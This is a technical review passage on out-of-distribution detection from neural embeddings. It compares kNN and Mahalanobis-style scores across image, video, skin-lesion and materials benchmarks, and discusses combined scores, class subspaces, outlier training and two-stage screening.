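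### Does the kNN score beat Mahalanobis distance?

Sun and colleagues made the case for kNN in 2022 by comparing both scores on the same networks. These are their average FPR95 figures, which count accepted OOD inputs:

| ID dataset | Encoder | kNN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, contrastive training | 11.1% | 16.5% |
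| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101, contrastive training | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 54.7% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, contrastive training | 38.5% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 38.0% | 63.2% |

On the confusable CIFAR-100 images, of which the CIFAR-10 detector with kNN accepted 38.8%, Mahalanobis distance accepted 45.5%.

The results behind these averages vary widely between test sets. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on three of the five OOD collections. It accepted 9.2% of the house numbers and 6.0% of the iSUN scenes, where kNN accepted 28.0% and 24.7%. But it accepted 67.7% of the LSUN scenes and 83.5% of Places365. Since iSUN and LSUN both show scenes, the subject of the pictures cannot explain why it caught most of one collection and missed most of the other.

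Sun and colleagues attribute the kNN score's lead to the Gaussian assumption. A statistical test rejected a Gaussian distribution for every class's embeddings, and they argue that the assumption is less plausible for ImageNet's many varied classes. However, a test on thousands of embeddings can detect departures from a Gaussian that are too small to affect a detector.

Scaling may account for part of the kNN score's lead over Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues scaled embeddings to length one for the kNN score but do not say whether they did the same for Mahalanobis distance. On the ordinary ImageNet network, Mahalanobis distance accepted between 97.0% and 98.5% of the plants and scenes, more than the 95% expected from guessing. Without scaling, the kNN score also did worse than guessing on ImageNet.

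Müller and Hein tested this explanation. Their method, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to length one before fitting the class averages and shared covariance. Without scaling, an embedding's length strongly influenced its Mahalanobis distance, and OOD inputs with short embeddings passed as known. Scaling weakened this influence and brought the features closer to a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Mahalanobis++ outperformed the kNN score in every case they considered.

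This reverses the 2022 ranking, so the earlier results don't establish that nearest-neighbour detectors are generally better than Gaussian ones. They compare particular versions of the two methods, one of which may have lacked a simple correction.

### How the shape of the classes affects the result

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer a more controlled comparison on a different task, identifying ImageNet pictures that a classifier mislabels. A misclassified picture resembles a confusable input because both can lie near a class they do not belong to, but an OOD detector should accept the misclassified picture and flag the confusable input.

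For each of six encoders, the 512 principal directions were removed from the embedding. Every score compared the remainder with correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The table also shows excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and higher when extreme values are more common.

| Encoder | Features left | Excess kurtosis | Shared covariance | Per-class covariance | Gaussian mixture | Per-class kNN |
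|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 256 | 0.12 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.740 | 0.747 |
| DINOv2 | 256 | 0.24 | 0.707 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,536 | 1.04 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 512 | 1.09 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1,280 | 1.10 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Swin-B | 512 | 2.07 | 0.754 | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.760 |

The best parametric model depends on the encoder. The model with separate covariances does best on the two encoders whose features are nearly Gaussian and worst on the other four. Per-class kNN does best on those four and is at most 0.006 behind on the first two, so it is a safe choice when the shape of the feature distribution is unknown.

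Shin and Kim attribute the failure of separate covariances to extreme values. The number of features is another possible cause. The two encoders with nearly Gaussian features also have the fewest features left, at 256, which is few enough to estimate a covariance from about 1,300 images per class. ResNet-50 has 1,536 left, more than the number of images per class. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

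The differences between scores are small, ranging from 0.009 to 0.028 on a single encoder. Restricting the detector to the predicted class mattered more. On ViT-B/16, this choice changed the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the choice of distance.

The ordinary kNN score searches the whole bank, and for this task it paid a high price. Shin and Kim also tested complete detectors on the full embeddings, using pictures with added noise, blur and other changes, as well as drawings and unusually hard photographs. The AUROCs for spotting wrong predictions, averaged over 77 such tests, were:

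| Encoder | Ordinary kNN | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis distance | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.494 | 0.423 | 0.456 | 0.504 | 0.707 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.525 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.754 |

Scaling changed Mahalanobis distance by at most 0.033 here, so scaling cannot explain the gap of almost 0.3 on ConvNeXt-B. Blurring may move a picture away from all known images whether or not the classifier still recognises it, and the ordinary kNN score responds to that movement. Measuring distance to class averages may keep more information about the classes. But this approach did worse than guessing on ViT-B/16, where ViM was much better than the other four detectors.

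However, ViM was sensitive to the number of principal directions removed. Changing this number altered the AUROC of a ViM-style residual by 0.014 to 0.151, depending on the encoder. The highest class probability, which does not require removing any directions, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on all three encoders in the table.

### When both kinds of score fail

Two other studies compared the scores on the same embeddings and found hardly any difference. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) looked for unusual frames in surveillance video, such as those showing a bicycle on a pedestrian walkway. Four frozen encoders produced one embedding per frame, and the reference data contained only normal frames. One detector used similarity to the five nearest normal frames, and the other fitted a single Gaussian.

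Averaged over the encoders and three datasets, the AUROC was 0.707 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.704 for Mahalanobis distance when the reference and test frames came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, the AUROCs were 0.505 and 0.497 respectively.

An embedding of a whole frame contains a lot of information about the scene, so frames from a new camera may lie far from the reference frames whether or not anything unusual happens in them. A Gaussian fitted to frames from the old scene has the same problem as a nearest-neighbour bank of those frames, so switching to a parametric score doesn't help.

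All four encoders had an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.511 across datasets, so their ranking there is probably chance variation. Rashidi nevertheless concludes that the strongest encoder transfers worst, because DINOv2 had the highest AUROC within a dataset (0.725) and the lowest across datasets (0.490).

Collecting normal frames from the new camera would address the change of scene, but an AUROC of about 0.70 is still too low for practical use. To catch 90% of unusual frames within the same dataset, the nearest-neighbour detector typically flagged 73% of normal frames, or about 26,400 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

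The second study concerns skin lesions. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined encoders trained to classify lesions while hiding which of two collections a picture came from. One collection, ISIC, contains images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The other, PAD-UFES, contains smartphone photographs. Tran treated ISIC as ID and PAD-UFES as OOD, and averaged the AUROCs over 13 trained networks:

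| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.402 |
| kNN, k = 10 | 0.414 |
| Cosine distance to the nearest class average | 0.418 |
| Kernel density estimate per class | 0.417 |
| ViM | 0.387 |
| Energy | 0.447 |

All six did worse than guessing because the smartphone photographs tended to look more typical than new ISIC images. In one group of networks, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for the smartphone photographs and 13.5 for the ISIC images.

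Some of the networks had an extra penalty that raised the ratio between the embeddings' largest and smallest variances from about 76 to 5,330. Mahalanobis distance depends directly on these variances, yet its AUROC stayed between 0.39 and 0.41.

The embeddings did contain information that distinguishes the two collections. Linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, with labels for the two collections, told the collections apart with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 0.80 to 0.82, so a linear classifier alone would have underestimated how much information the embeddings contained.

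With an ordinary ResNet-50, which was not trained to hide the source, the average AUROC was 0.83 for the distance-based scores and at least 0.98 for the trained classifiers. Tran used only one such network, and it produced 2,048 features instead of 16, so the special training may not account for the whole difference between encoders. Still, changing the encoder raised the AUROC of the distance-based scores by about 0.4, while switching from one distance-based score to another changed it by about 0.02.

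The failure may also be partly desirable, because a smartphone photograph of a known type of lesion would count as in-distribution under OpenOOD's definition, and the encoder's training was meant to make the source of the picture irrelevant.

### What supervised probes measure

The classifiers that Tran trained on embeddings are supervised probes, like Li and colleagues' oracle. They belong in a separate category from both kNN and parametric detectors because they need labelled OOD inputs. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the best weights are

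w = Σ⁻¹(μ_out − μ_in),

where μ_in and μ_out are the average ID and OOD embeddings. Mahalanobis distance uses Σ and the ID averages, but not μ_out. It therefore has to treat a deviation of three standard deviations as equally suspicious in every direction.

A probe's score measures how well a classifier can separate these particular OOD inputs using the embedding. It doesn't measure how well the probe would detect other kinds of OOD input, and it isn't a fair benchmark for a detector that has only ID data.

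In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) used probes in this diagnostic way on a large set of materials. They trained four types of graph neural network, which represent a crystal as connected atoms, to predict five physical properties. They treated one group of materials at a time as OOD, such as carbides or cubic crystals, which produced 264 combinations of property, network and group.

All 15 unsupervised detectors were close to chance, with mean AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. The best was a kNN score with k = 1, which compared each embedding with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. With k = 20, the kNN score reached 0.512, about the same as a Gaussian-based Mahalanobis detector at 0.513 and the residual part of ViM at 0.509. The linear probe reached only 0.543, and the small neural network probe 0.542.

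These averages combine two different situations:

| Predicted property | Mean of 15 detectors | Best detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.522 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
| Shear modulus (resistance to change of shape) | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.494 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Frequency of atomic vibrations | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.499 |

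For the last three properties, neither the detectors nor the probes did better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the encoders. Even when ID and OOD materials differed substantially in chemical composition, the probes could not separate their embeddings. Predicting the property evidently did not require preserving that difference.

For refractive index and shear modulus, linear probes recovered information that the detectors missed. Yu and colleagues attribute a failure to the detectors when a linear probe scores at least 0.05 above the detectors' average, as it did for both properties. The evidence is weaker when the probes are compared with the best single detector, which they beat by only 0.03 and 0.04.

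The probe's advantage also came from a minority of cases. On some groups of materials it had an AUROC of 0.7 to 1.0, while the best detector stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. To check for chance results, Yu and colleagues retrained the linear probe with shuffled labels. The real labels gave significantly better results at the 1% level in only 16 of 56 combinations for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. For most groups, then, there was little sign of usable information in the embeddings, even where the poor results had been attributed to the detectors.

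Some misses in this benchmark don't matter, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the network's predictions were at least as accurate for OOD materials as for known ones. In the other 153, the best detector's AUROC was about 0.18 higher on average when the ratio of OOD error to ID error was twice as large.

### When the score matters and when the encoder decides

The choice of score matters when one formula magnifies a difference in the embedding that another suppresses. On confusable inputs, kNN did better with Uppaal and colleagues' news headlines, but Mahalanobis distance did better with Yang and colleagues' teacher-guided image encoders, so neither score can be relied on to catch such inputs.

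Developers can partly base the choice of detector on in-distribution data, by checking whether classes are roughly Gaussian, whether embedding length varies widely, and whether each class has enough examples to estimate its own covariance matrix.

The encoder determines the result when it has removed the relevant difference between known and unknown inputs or mixed them too closely. Poor results from several scores suggest this has happened but don't prove it, as the skin-lesion probes showed.

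## What narrows the gap?

If the embedding still contains the difference between a confusable input and a known one, developers can try to recover it by adding a second score to the distance or by measuring distance in fewer directions. Otherwise, they have to supply new information. Many published remedies improve detection of far outliers about as much as detection of confusable inputs, so the gap can remain.

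### Adding the classifier's confidence

A classifier is often unsure about an input that lies between two classes, but it can be very confident about an input far from all of them. Distance can correct that overconfidence. Nearest Neighbor Guidance, the method of Park and colleagues, therefore multiplies the two signals:

S(x) = E(x) × G(x), with G(x) = (1/k) Σ E(xᵢ) cos(zᵢ, z).

E(x) is the classifier's confidence, by default ln Σ exp(l_c), where l_c are its class scores. The embedding of the new input is z, and the sum covers the k bank images with the highest values of E(xᵢ) cos(zᵢ, z). Neighbours with higher classifier confidence therefore count for more. A high S means that the input looks known, whereas a high kNN score means that it looks unfamiliar.

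In an invented example, all the neighbours have a confidence of 10:

| Input | Confidence | Similarity to neighbours | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 10 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Far outlier | 12 | 0.30 | 36 |
| Confusable, between two classes | 8 | 0.78 | 62 |
| Confusable, inside one class | 10 | 0.80 | 80 |

By confidence alone, the far outlier would look like the most normal input, and by similarity alone, the third input would barely differ from the known one. Their product handles both cases, but it cannot help with the last input, which looks known by either measure.

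With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the method accepted 27.8% of OOD images on average over five collections, compared with 42.7% for kNN and 40.0% for energy. Multiplying the usual kNN and energy scores gave 33.5%, while G(x) alone gave 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from favouring confident neighbours. The five collections were plants, textures, varied photographs and two sets of scenes, so these results provide little evidence of how the method handles confusable images.

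Shin and Kim tested Park and colleagues' method on the OpenOOD groups. Its near AUROC was 0.06 to 0.09 higher than that of kNN with their three ResNets, but lower with the other four classifiers. On ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC fell to 0.41 for both near and far images, which is worse than guessing. Energy was already a poor score on that network, and Park and colleagues warn that their method needs a good confidence score to start from. Across their own tests, its error rate had a correlation of 0.94 with that of energy.

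### Adding a second distance

COMBOOD replaces the confidence score with a Gaussian one. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024), in *COMBOOD*, add two logarithmic terms:

S(x) = −√n ln r + ln N(v; μ, Σ + I).

Here r is the kNN distance, n is the number of values in an embedding, and N is the density of a single Gaussian fitted to a second set of features, v. Adding the identity matrix, I, keeps directions with very little variation from dominating. In the best version, v holds the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network, so it can contain information that the final embedding has lost.

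| ID dataset | kNN near | COMBOOD near | kNN far | COMBOOD far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The gap grew on both CIFAR datasets because detection improved more for far outliers than for confusable images. Detection of confusable images got worse on CIFAR-100. The largest improvement there was on house numbers, from 0.842 to 0.977. Extreme activations are probably better at revealing an unusual appearance than an unfamiliar class. The ImageNet figures follow the older OpenOOD grouping, which counts plants and OpenImage-O as near outliers, so they are not comparable with Shin and Kim's results for near outliers.

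### Separating confidence from membership

Yang, Kim and Bahk (*CORE*, 2026) object that such combinations draw both signals from the same features, so a bad embedding can spoil both. For Nearest Neighbor Guidance, they measured a correlation of 0.75 between the two signals, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and house numbers as OOD. The objection applies less to COMBOOD, because its best version uses different features for each distance.

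CORE splits the embedding first:

1. Take the classifier's weights w for the predicted class, and divide the embedding z into a part along w and a remainder, z⊥ = z − (z·w/‖w‖²)w.
2. For each class, average the remainders of its training images and keep the direction of the result.
3. For a new input, compute the cosine between its remainder and the stored direction of its predicted class. This is the membership score.
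4. Standardise the membership score and the energy-based confidence using ID data, then add them.

Suppose w points along the first of three axes, and the remainders of a known class point along the second. Inputs at (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) get the same score for that class, but their membership scores are 1 and 0, respectively.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two signals fail almost independently because the two parts are at right angles. Geometry alone doesn't guarantee independence, because the remainder still affects the scores of the other classes, which enter the confidence term. The measured correlation on ID images ranged from 0.06 to 0.49, depending on the network.

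These AUROCs are averages over the OpenOOD near and far groups, calculated from the results for individual datasets:

| ID dataset and encoder | Group | kNN | Energy | Nearest Neighbor Guidance | COMBOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Near | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
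| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Far | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | Near | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | Far | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-B | Near | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-B | Far | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

CORE helps on Swin-B, where it scores 0.13 higher than kNN on near images and 0.06 higher on far ones. But on ResNet-50 it does no better than plain energy on near images, and on CIFAR-100 it does slightly worse than kNN. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the membership score weakens when unknown classes are very similar to known ones, because the remainders of both point in similar directions.

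The ImageNet rows also understate how well kNN can do, because every method had only 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. With all the images, the kNN score's average AUROC over all eight OOD collections rose from 0.45 to 0.78 on ViT-B/16, while CORE's rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. CORE still led by 0.05 to 0.08 on the three ImageNet networks with full data, so it is the better score in these tests, and much better when the bank has to be small.

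### A small subspace for each class

Shin and Kim designed PLUS specifically for confusable images. It can be added to any existing score, and it checks for deviations in the few directions that are most active for the predicted class.

Developers prepare it with ID data only:

1. Scale the training embeddings to length one and train a sparse autoencoder on them. The autoencoder has 6,144 neurons, of which at most 32 are active for any image. Each neuron corresponds to a direction in the embedding space.
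2. For each class, select the 16 neurons with the highest average activation.
3. Turn their 16 directions into perpendicular axes, which form the columns of a matrix Q_c.
4. Project the class's training embeddings onto these axes and calculate their covariance Σ_c, adding 0.001 to each variance for stability.

If the classifier assigns a new embedding z to class c, and m_c is the average embedding of that class, its deviation along the 16 axes is d = Q_cᵀ(z − m_c). The add-on score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

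q(z) = dᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ d.

To combine q with a base score A, such as the kNN score, developers standardise both on correctly classified validation images and calculate

S = A′ + 0.5 q′.

A confusable image might have a kNN score 0.5 standard deviations above the ID average and a q 3 standard deviations above it, for a combined score of 2. A far outlier with a kNN score 4 standard deviations above average and an average q would still score 4.

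The Gaussian example with 512 directions shows why a small subspace can help. A shift of three standard deviations in one direction gave an AUROC of 0.58 when distance covered all 512. If the same direction is among the 16, the formula gives

Φ(9 / (2√(16 + 9))) = Φ(0.90) = 0.82.

If the shift lies outside the 16 directions, q does no better than guessing, so the method depends on choosing directions in which unknown classes differ.

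Shin and Kim obtained these AUROCs when they added PLUS to the kNN score:

| Classifier | Near, kNN | Near, with PLUS | Far, kNN | Far, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.846 | 0.885 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.753 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Swin-T | 0.714 | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
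| ViT-B/16 | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| Average | 0.726 | 0.772 | 0.905 | 0.925 |

Near results for kNN improved on every classifier, and the average gap fell from 0.18 to 0.15. PLUS raised the near AUROC of all 18 base scores, not only kNN, on all seven classifiers (126 cases). Adding it also improved all 714 tested combinations of two existing scores, so it contributes something those scores lack.

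Detection worsens mainly on Textures, where the kNN score's AUROC with ViT-B/16 fell from 0.911 to 0.897. A close-up of a surface deviates little along the predicted class's active directions, so q is a weak signal for it. The largest drop in AUROC across all base scores and far datasets was about 0.018.

Both the choice of directions and the separate covariances matter. Shin and Kim tested this with Mahalanobis++, the Gaussian detector that scales embeddings to length one. Neither 16 random directions nor 16 random autoencoder neurons improved its results on near images. When all classes shared one covariance, the selected neurons gave almost no gain on ResNet-50. The autoencoder itself is less important. Finding each class's directions by ordinary principal component analysis gave the same average near AUROC over seven classifiers as the autoencoder, 0.797, although the results varied more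 between classifiers.

Mahalanobis++ alone had a higher near AUROC than kNN with PLUS on five of the seven classifiers, and a higher far AUROC on six. A developer who can replace the kNN score may therefore gain as much from switching to Mahalanobis++ as from adding PLUS. Adding PLUS to Mahalanobis++ raised its average near AUROC from 0.778 to 0.797 and lowered its far AUROC slightly, from 0.939 to 0.936.

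PLUS requires little compute. Training the autoencoder on stored Swin-T embeddings took 7 to 9 minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring an image takes less than a microsecond once its embedding is ready.

### Changing which neighbours count

Another approach keeps the kNN score but changes the neighbourhood. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, search each class separately. If r is the ordinary kNN distance and r_c is the distance to the k-th neighbour within class c, their score is

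S = r + min_c r_c − (average of r_c over the other classes).

An ordinary input might be at distance 1 from its own class and at an average distance of 6 from the others, which gives a score of 1 + 1 − 6 = −4. An unknown input between classes might be at distance 1.5 from the nearest class and at an average distance of 3.5 from the others, which gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 3.5 = −0.5. The score rises because the input is close to several classes at once. An unknown input deep inside one class would still score −4.

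These distances were measured between vectors of class scores instead of embeddings. With 5,000 handwritten digits as training data, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets rose from 0.922 to 0.940. AUROC rose on clothing and Japanese characters but fell slightly on printed letters and on handwritten characters from other alphabets. With only 500 training images, the average fell from 0.860 to 0.849, perhaps because 50 examples per class are too few to describe a neighbourhood well.

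The gain was larger with a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty by keeping many plausible sets of weights. When Raina and Schmah trained on 5,000 images and averaged the class scores over 500 such sets, class-conditioned distances raised the average AUROC from 0.925 to 0.964. The images were small and showed simple symbols, so the result may not hold for ImageNet's sea lions and elephant seals.

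Subspace nearest-neighbour detection reduces the number of features. Ghosal and colleagues' version wrongly accepted fewer inputs of both kinds, but the proportional reduction was larger for far outliers (19%) than for confusable images (14%). Dual-Space KNN also changes how much different directions count, but it improved detection on some far datasets and worsened it on others.

Soft clustering could address a different problem in text, where one document may belong to several topics. Each text gets a membership share p_j in every cluster j, for example in proportion to exp(κ cos(z, μ_j)), where μ_j is the cluster's average direction and κ controls how sharply the shares differ. The detector then sums the text's distances to the clusters, weighted by these shares. An article about a chipmaker's profits could count as half business and half technology, and would not look unusual merely because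 it fits neither topic perfectly.

Whether soft clustering helps depends on the encoder. In Uppaal and colleagues' pretrained model, topic averages were 3 degrees apart, while a headline was typically 9 degrees from its own topic's average. With two topics and κ = 100, a typical headline would get shares of about 53% and 47%, so the clusters would add almost no information. Fine-tuning moved the topic averages 89 degrees apart, which would make the shares informative, but a new topic inside an existing cluster would still look normal. The benefit of soft clustering for confusable text is inferred from these angles rather than measured.

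### Training on examples of what to reject

Changing the score cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded, but training on OOD examples can give the encoder a reason to keep it. Outlier exposure, a common method, adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

L = L_class + α L_out.

L_class is low when the classifier labels known inputs correctly. L_out is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for an outlier, and α sets the weight of L_out. With ten classes, L_out is 2.3 when each class gets 10%, but 6.1 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. To keep both terms low, the network has to tell outliers apart from known inputs.

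Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 itself. Its accuracy on altered versions of known images fell by more than 10%, presumably because it had learned to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unusual pictures.

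Another option is to add a class for "none of these". In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

A linear example shows why such gains may not transfer. Suppose known inputs vary equally in 512 independent directions, and developers train a supervised probe on near-misses shifted by three standard deviations in the first direction. The probe learns to score inputs only by their position along that direction, and it detects new inputs of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.98. If an unknown class is shifted by the same amount at an angle of 60 degrees to the first direction, its shift along that direction is 3 × cos 60°, or 1.5 standard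 deviations, and the AUROC falls to 0.86. At a right angle, the AUROC is 0.50, lower than the 0.58 that plain distance would achieve.

Labelled near-misses are therefore most useful when the same kinds of mistake recur. A bank could collect requests that its chatbot wrongly accepted, such as questions about due dates, and train on those. It should also keep the distance score, because the next unsupported request may be of a different kind. Teacher-Guided Training needs no OOD examples because it takes extra information from a general encoder, but its average gain on confusable images came from one dataset.

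### Does the basic mismatch remain?

Li and colleagues argue that combining scores and training on outliers both leave the underlying problem unsolved. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class fits, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

Adding standardised Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Including confidence can also cause new false alarms, because a known photograph with several objects may fit several classes and so get low confidence. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

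The mathematical part of their argument holds. A classifier computes its class scores from the embedding, so adding confidence to distance cannot recover information the embedding lacks. The same applies to CORE and PLUS. COMBOOD can use additional information from earlier layers, but it improved results on far outliers more than on near ones.

However, PLUS improved results on all 126 combinations in its experiments, which suggests that a better way of combining scores can recover useful information consistently, not just on selected benchmarks. The scores that Li and colleagues tested may have combined signals that were too similar, or given too much weight to irrelevant directions.

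The remaining error is large. PLUS reduced the kNN score's average near error (1 minus AUROC) by 17%, from 0.274 to 0.228, and its far error by 21%, from 0.095 to 0.075. Some of the remaining near error comes from mislabelled images in SSB-hard, but on the cleaner NINCO dataset the average AUROC rose only from 0.801 to 0.833.

Much of the gain from PLUS brings kNN level with softmax, a simpler score. On the same classifiers, softmax averaged a near AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.772 for kNN with PLUS. On far images, kNN with PLUS did much better than softmax, at 0.925 against 0.852. PLUS therefore removes kNN's deficit on near images while keeping its advantage on far ones.

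The improvement looks smaller when the threshold is set to catch 95% of near images. At that setting, a kNN detector on ConvNeXt-B flagged 67% of known images without PLUS and 61% with it. The best near result among all 126 combinations, also on ConvNeXt-B, was an AUROC of 0.850, but that detector still flagged 53% of known images when catching 95% of near ones.

These figures don't show how much of the remaining error any score could remove. An oracle classifier trained on the same near images would help estimate that.

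### Screening first, checking the rest

Distance catches far outliers better than it catches confusable inputs, so developers could use it as a first stage and run a slower check on the inputs it accepts. For text, a language model could read each request together with a description of what the system supports. For images, a specialised classifier or a person could do the second check.

Results from the two-encoder detector directly support one part of this design. Its screen, which used frozen DINOv2 features, removed most errors on inputs from other domains but almost none on withheld classes from the same domain. A distance screen can therefore handle far inputs, but the second stage has to add new information about confusable ones. The case for combining a distance screen with a language model is inferred from separate results.

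False alarms from both stages count toward the same limit. If the first stage flags 1% of known inputs and the second flags 4% of those that pass, the total false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or just under 5%.

The second stage can take much longer than the first. Suppose a chatbot receives 9,900 supported requests, 50 far outliers and 50 confusable requests. The first stage flags 1% of the supported requests and catches 45 far outliers and 5 confusable requests, which leaves 9,851 requests for the second stage. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per question for GPT-4o. At that speed, checking the remaining requests one after another would take almost nine hours. The distance search would take less than a second once the embeddings were ready.

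GPT-4o caught 59% of unsupported messages in that study and wrongly flagged 16% of supported questions. At those rates, the second stage would catch about 30 of the remaining 50 unsupported requests but cause nearly 1,570 false alarms, compared with 99 from the first stage. The unsupported messages in the study came from 4chan, so the rates for confusable requests could differ. Newer language models may also do much better.

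The screen saves little computing time because most requests are supported and pass through it to the second stage. Sending only the most distant requests there would save more time, but it would miss most of the confusable ones, which most need checking. If confusable requests have the same range and spread of distances as supported ones, checking the most distant 10% of requests would cover only about 10% of the confusable ones. Developers could instead reserve the slower check for requests where a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as payments.
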